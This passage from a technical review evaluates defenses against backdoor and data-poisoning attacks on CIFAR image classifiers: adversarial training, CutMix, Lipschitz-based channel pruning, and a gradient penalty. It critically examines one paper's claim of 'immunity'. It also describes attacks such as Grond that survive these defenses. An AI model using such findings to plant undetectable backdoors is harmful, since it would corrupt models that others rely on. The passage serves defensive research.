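Later experiments show that the outcome depends on the perturbations used in training. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) also placed a patch on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, but on only 0.5% of the training set. The backdoor became more effective as the l∞ radius grew to 12/255, as in Weng and colleagues' work. At 16/255 its success rate fell to nearly zero, but ordinary accuracy had dropped to about 70%. Weng's team still measured a 99.9% success rate at that radius, perhaps because they normally used ten times as much poison.

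Adversarial training worked much better against patches when it shifted pixels instead of changing their values. Training with small distortions of this kind reduced the patch's success rate from 100% to 3%, with 84% ordinary accuracy. Random distortions that lowered accuracy by the same amount left the success rate at 45%, so searching for the worst-case distortion adds protection. Distortion may also help because the patch no longer looks like the trigger.

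The ranking was different when the trigger was a faint picture blended over the whole image. Distortions did little against this attack, while l∞ adversarial training with a radius of only 4/255 cut its success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%. A blended trigger changes each pixel less than a black and white patch does, so an l∞ perturbation can cancel or imitate more of it.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can train against both kinds of perturbation. In experiments by Gao and colleagues on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average success rate of seven attacks from 97.2% to 2.4%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. A repair method that needs some clean examples left a success rate of 7.8% with 88.2% accuracy. On CIFAR-100, one attack with a blended trigger still succeeded 22.9% of the time after the combined training, and accuracy fell from 76% to 57%.

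Geiping and colleagues also tried patches in place of perturbations. During training, they pasted a piece of one image into another and mixed the labels to match, an existing technique called CutMix. This reduced the success rate of an attack triggered by a small logo from 79.7% to 25.6%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Searching for the worst patch gave no protection against the logo and took six hours, compared with 17 minutes for random pieces. It may have failed because finding the worst patch is a hard optimisation problem and the search did not solve it well.

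Some results do not fit a simple rule about trigger size. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), a backdoor worked every time after ordinary training but at most 5% of the time after adversarial training with projected gradient descent. As the share of poisoned data grew, the network's error on adversarially perturbed training examples rose from 9% to 41%, which suggests that it was not fitting the poisoned examples. Such a rise could also warn a trainer that the data are corrupt. By contrast, *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) presents an attack called Grond, whose trigger is itself an adversarial perturbation. Adversarial training made three types of CIFAR-10 network much more robust to ordinary attacks but did not lower Grond's success rate.

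### Removing steep channels

A defender can look for a backdoor after the network has been trained. A convolutional layer produces several outputs, called channels, and a backdoor often works through a few that react unusually strongly to the trigger. In 2022, Zheng and colleagues proposed a way to remove such channels without using any data. They compute an upper bound on each channel's Lipschitz constant from its weights, including the rescaling by batch normalisation, and remove the channels whose bounds are far above the average for their layer. For example, if the bounds in a layer average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, a threshold of three standard deviations above the average removes every channel whose bound exceeds 1.9.

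This method uses the Lipschitz constant more specifically than a penalty on the whole network does. A small patch has to outweigh the rest of the picture, so some part of the network must amplify it. The repair can fail if the attacker spreads that amplification over many channels. Plots of how strongly each neuron reacts to the trigger show prominent neurons for earlier attacks but not for Grond, so a rule that looks for outliers would probably miss Grond. The rule can also remove steep channels that the network needs, which lowers accuracy on clean data.

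### A gradient penalty against clustered poison

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studies backdoors in kernel ridge regression, which serves as a model of very wide networks. Suppose m poisoned examples lie close together and share the attacker's label y. Write k for the kernel value between a triggered test input and this cluster, and scale the kernel so that its value within the cluster is 1. If no other training examples matter much at the triggered input, the poison shifts the prediction there by

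k · y · m / (nλ + m),

where n is the size of the training set and λ the strength of the ridge penalty. With k = 1 and nλ = 10, ten poisoned examples shift the prediction by half of y, and 100 shift it by 91%.

Granziol then adds a penalty on the squared gradient, with strength κ. It is easiest to see the effect by splitting the function into waves of different frequencies ω. The model fits a share

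K(ω) / (K(ω) + λ + κω²)

of each wave, where K(ω) is the kernel's own weight for that frequency. With K(ω) = 1, λ = 0.1 and κ = 1, it fits 90% of a slow wave with ω = 0.1 but only 10% of a fast one with ω = 3. (Granziol calls this a high-pass filter, although it is the low frequencies that pass.) A poisoned cluster among clean examples with another label needs fast changes, so the penalty weakens it.

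The formula does not distinguish correct labels from wrong ones. Fitting a rare class or an intricate boundary also requires the model's output to change quickly, so the penalty hinders it as much as it hinders fitting wrong labels. Granziol proves that the model's effective number of free parameters falls whenever κ rises, so the penalty always reduces the model's ability to fit data. A Lipschitz cap has the same trade-off when some labels are wrong.

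The proof doesn't apply directly to the networks in the experiments. It assumes a penalty on the gradient of the prediction, whereas the networks have a penalty on the gradient of the loss. For squared loss, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the prediction times the residual, so it vanishes at a poisoned example once the model fits the attacker's label exactly.

A successful poison may also leave only a small gradient at the triggered input, so there is little for a gradient penalty to reduce. With a Gaussian kernel of width ℓ, the gradient at a distance r from the cluster is r/ℓ² times the shift in the prediction. If ℓ = 1 and r = 0.05, a shift of 1 gives a gradient of only 0.05. Granziol found signs of this in a CIFAR-10 network. In the last layer's features, the trigger reduced the average distance between images of other classes and the centre of the target class to between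 20% and 30% of its normal value. Accordingly, attacks in the experiments often succeeded before the trigger became detectable in the curvature of the loss, which Granziol proposes using to detect backdoors.

### How the squared penalty differs from adversarial training

To first order, l2 adversarial training adds ε times the gradient norm to the loss on each example, while Granziol adds a multiple of the squared norm. Like the root-mean-square penalty described earlier, the squared penalty acts mainly on the examples with the largest gradients and has little effect on those with small ones.

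Granziol gives a different reason for squaring, which is that the square measures sensitivity in all directions instead of only the worst one. For any one example, however, the two penalties rise and fall together, since one is a function of the other. Squaring also makes the analysis easier, because the average squared gradient is a sum of separate contributions from each direction.

### Testing the claim of immunity

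Granziol trained 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using a small L-shaped patch as the trigger and giving poisoned images the target label. Random cropping and flipping did not stop the attack on their own, but combining them with the penalty worked much better than either method alone. The table gives results at a 2% poisoning rate after 90 and 450 passes through the training data.

| Penalty strength κ | Accuracy, 90 passes | Attack success, 90 passes | Accuracy, 450 passes | Attack success, 450 passes |
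|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

The 6.6% attack success rate is close to what ordinary errors would produce. If the network's 24.8% of errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 2.8% of images would land in the target class anyway. But with longer training, the attack succeeds 70.7% of the time under the same penalty, so 90 passes may have been too few for the network to learn the trigger.

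Granziol concludes that longer training improves the trade-off between accuracy and safety. The table supports this only slightly. The strongest penalty with 450 passes gives almost the same accuracy and attack success as the middle penalty with 90 passes. At an attack success of about 82%, longer training raises accuracy by 1.4 points. None of the longer runs in the table comes near the 6.6%.

The paper nevertheless describes its results as "the first known neural networks which are immune to data poisoning". Its network experiments test only two triggers, the L-shaped patch and a slight warp of the image. The warp is not a demanding test, because Gao and colleagues found the same kind easy to remove with every type of adversarial training they tried. Granziol did not test correctly labelled poison, attacks on a single chosen input, small changes to every image, or an attacker who adapts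 to the penalty. Weng's team found that their gradient penalty made a correctly labelled backdoor more effective, which is direct evidence against a general claim of immunity. Granziol's experiments show that a strong penalty can suppress one relabelled patch, but only for a limited length of training and with a considerable loss of accuracy.

### Small changes and large patterns

Across the three kinds of attack, adversarial training works best when the poison depends on small changes to the input. When every training image carries a small perturbation, it reaches nearly the accuracy it would reach on clean data. It also stops most targeted attacks, though a version trained on poisons does so with a smaller loss of accuracy. A conspicuous patch still helps the network predict the label after any small perturbation, so adversarial training can leave the backdoor intact or strengthen it. Some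 attacks that use small changes also succeed, and both Wen and colleagues' entangled features and Grond's trigger cause harm despite adversarial training.

Adversarial training can sometimes protect against a large pattern too, if the trainer knows where it is. Tao and colleagues used a two-class dataset in which each picture has an easy handwritten digit above a harder CIFAR-10 photograph. Ordinary networks learn only the digit, as they might learn a trigger, and one of them fell to 49.1% accuracy when the digits were random. Earlier adversarial training with a radius of 0.3 over the whole picture reached 51.6%. When Tao and colleagues let the adversary change the digit without limit but not the photograph, the network reached 91.2%. This method requires knowing which part of the picture to distrust, and someone training on scraped pictures rarely knows that.
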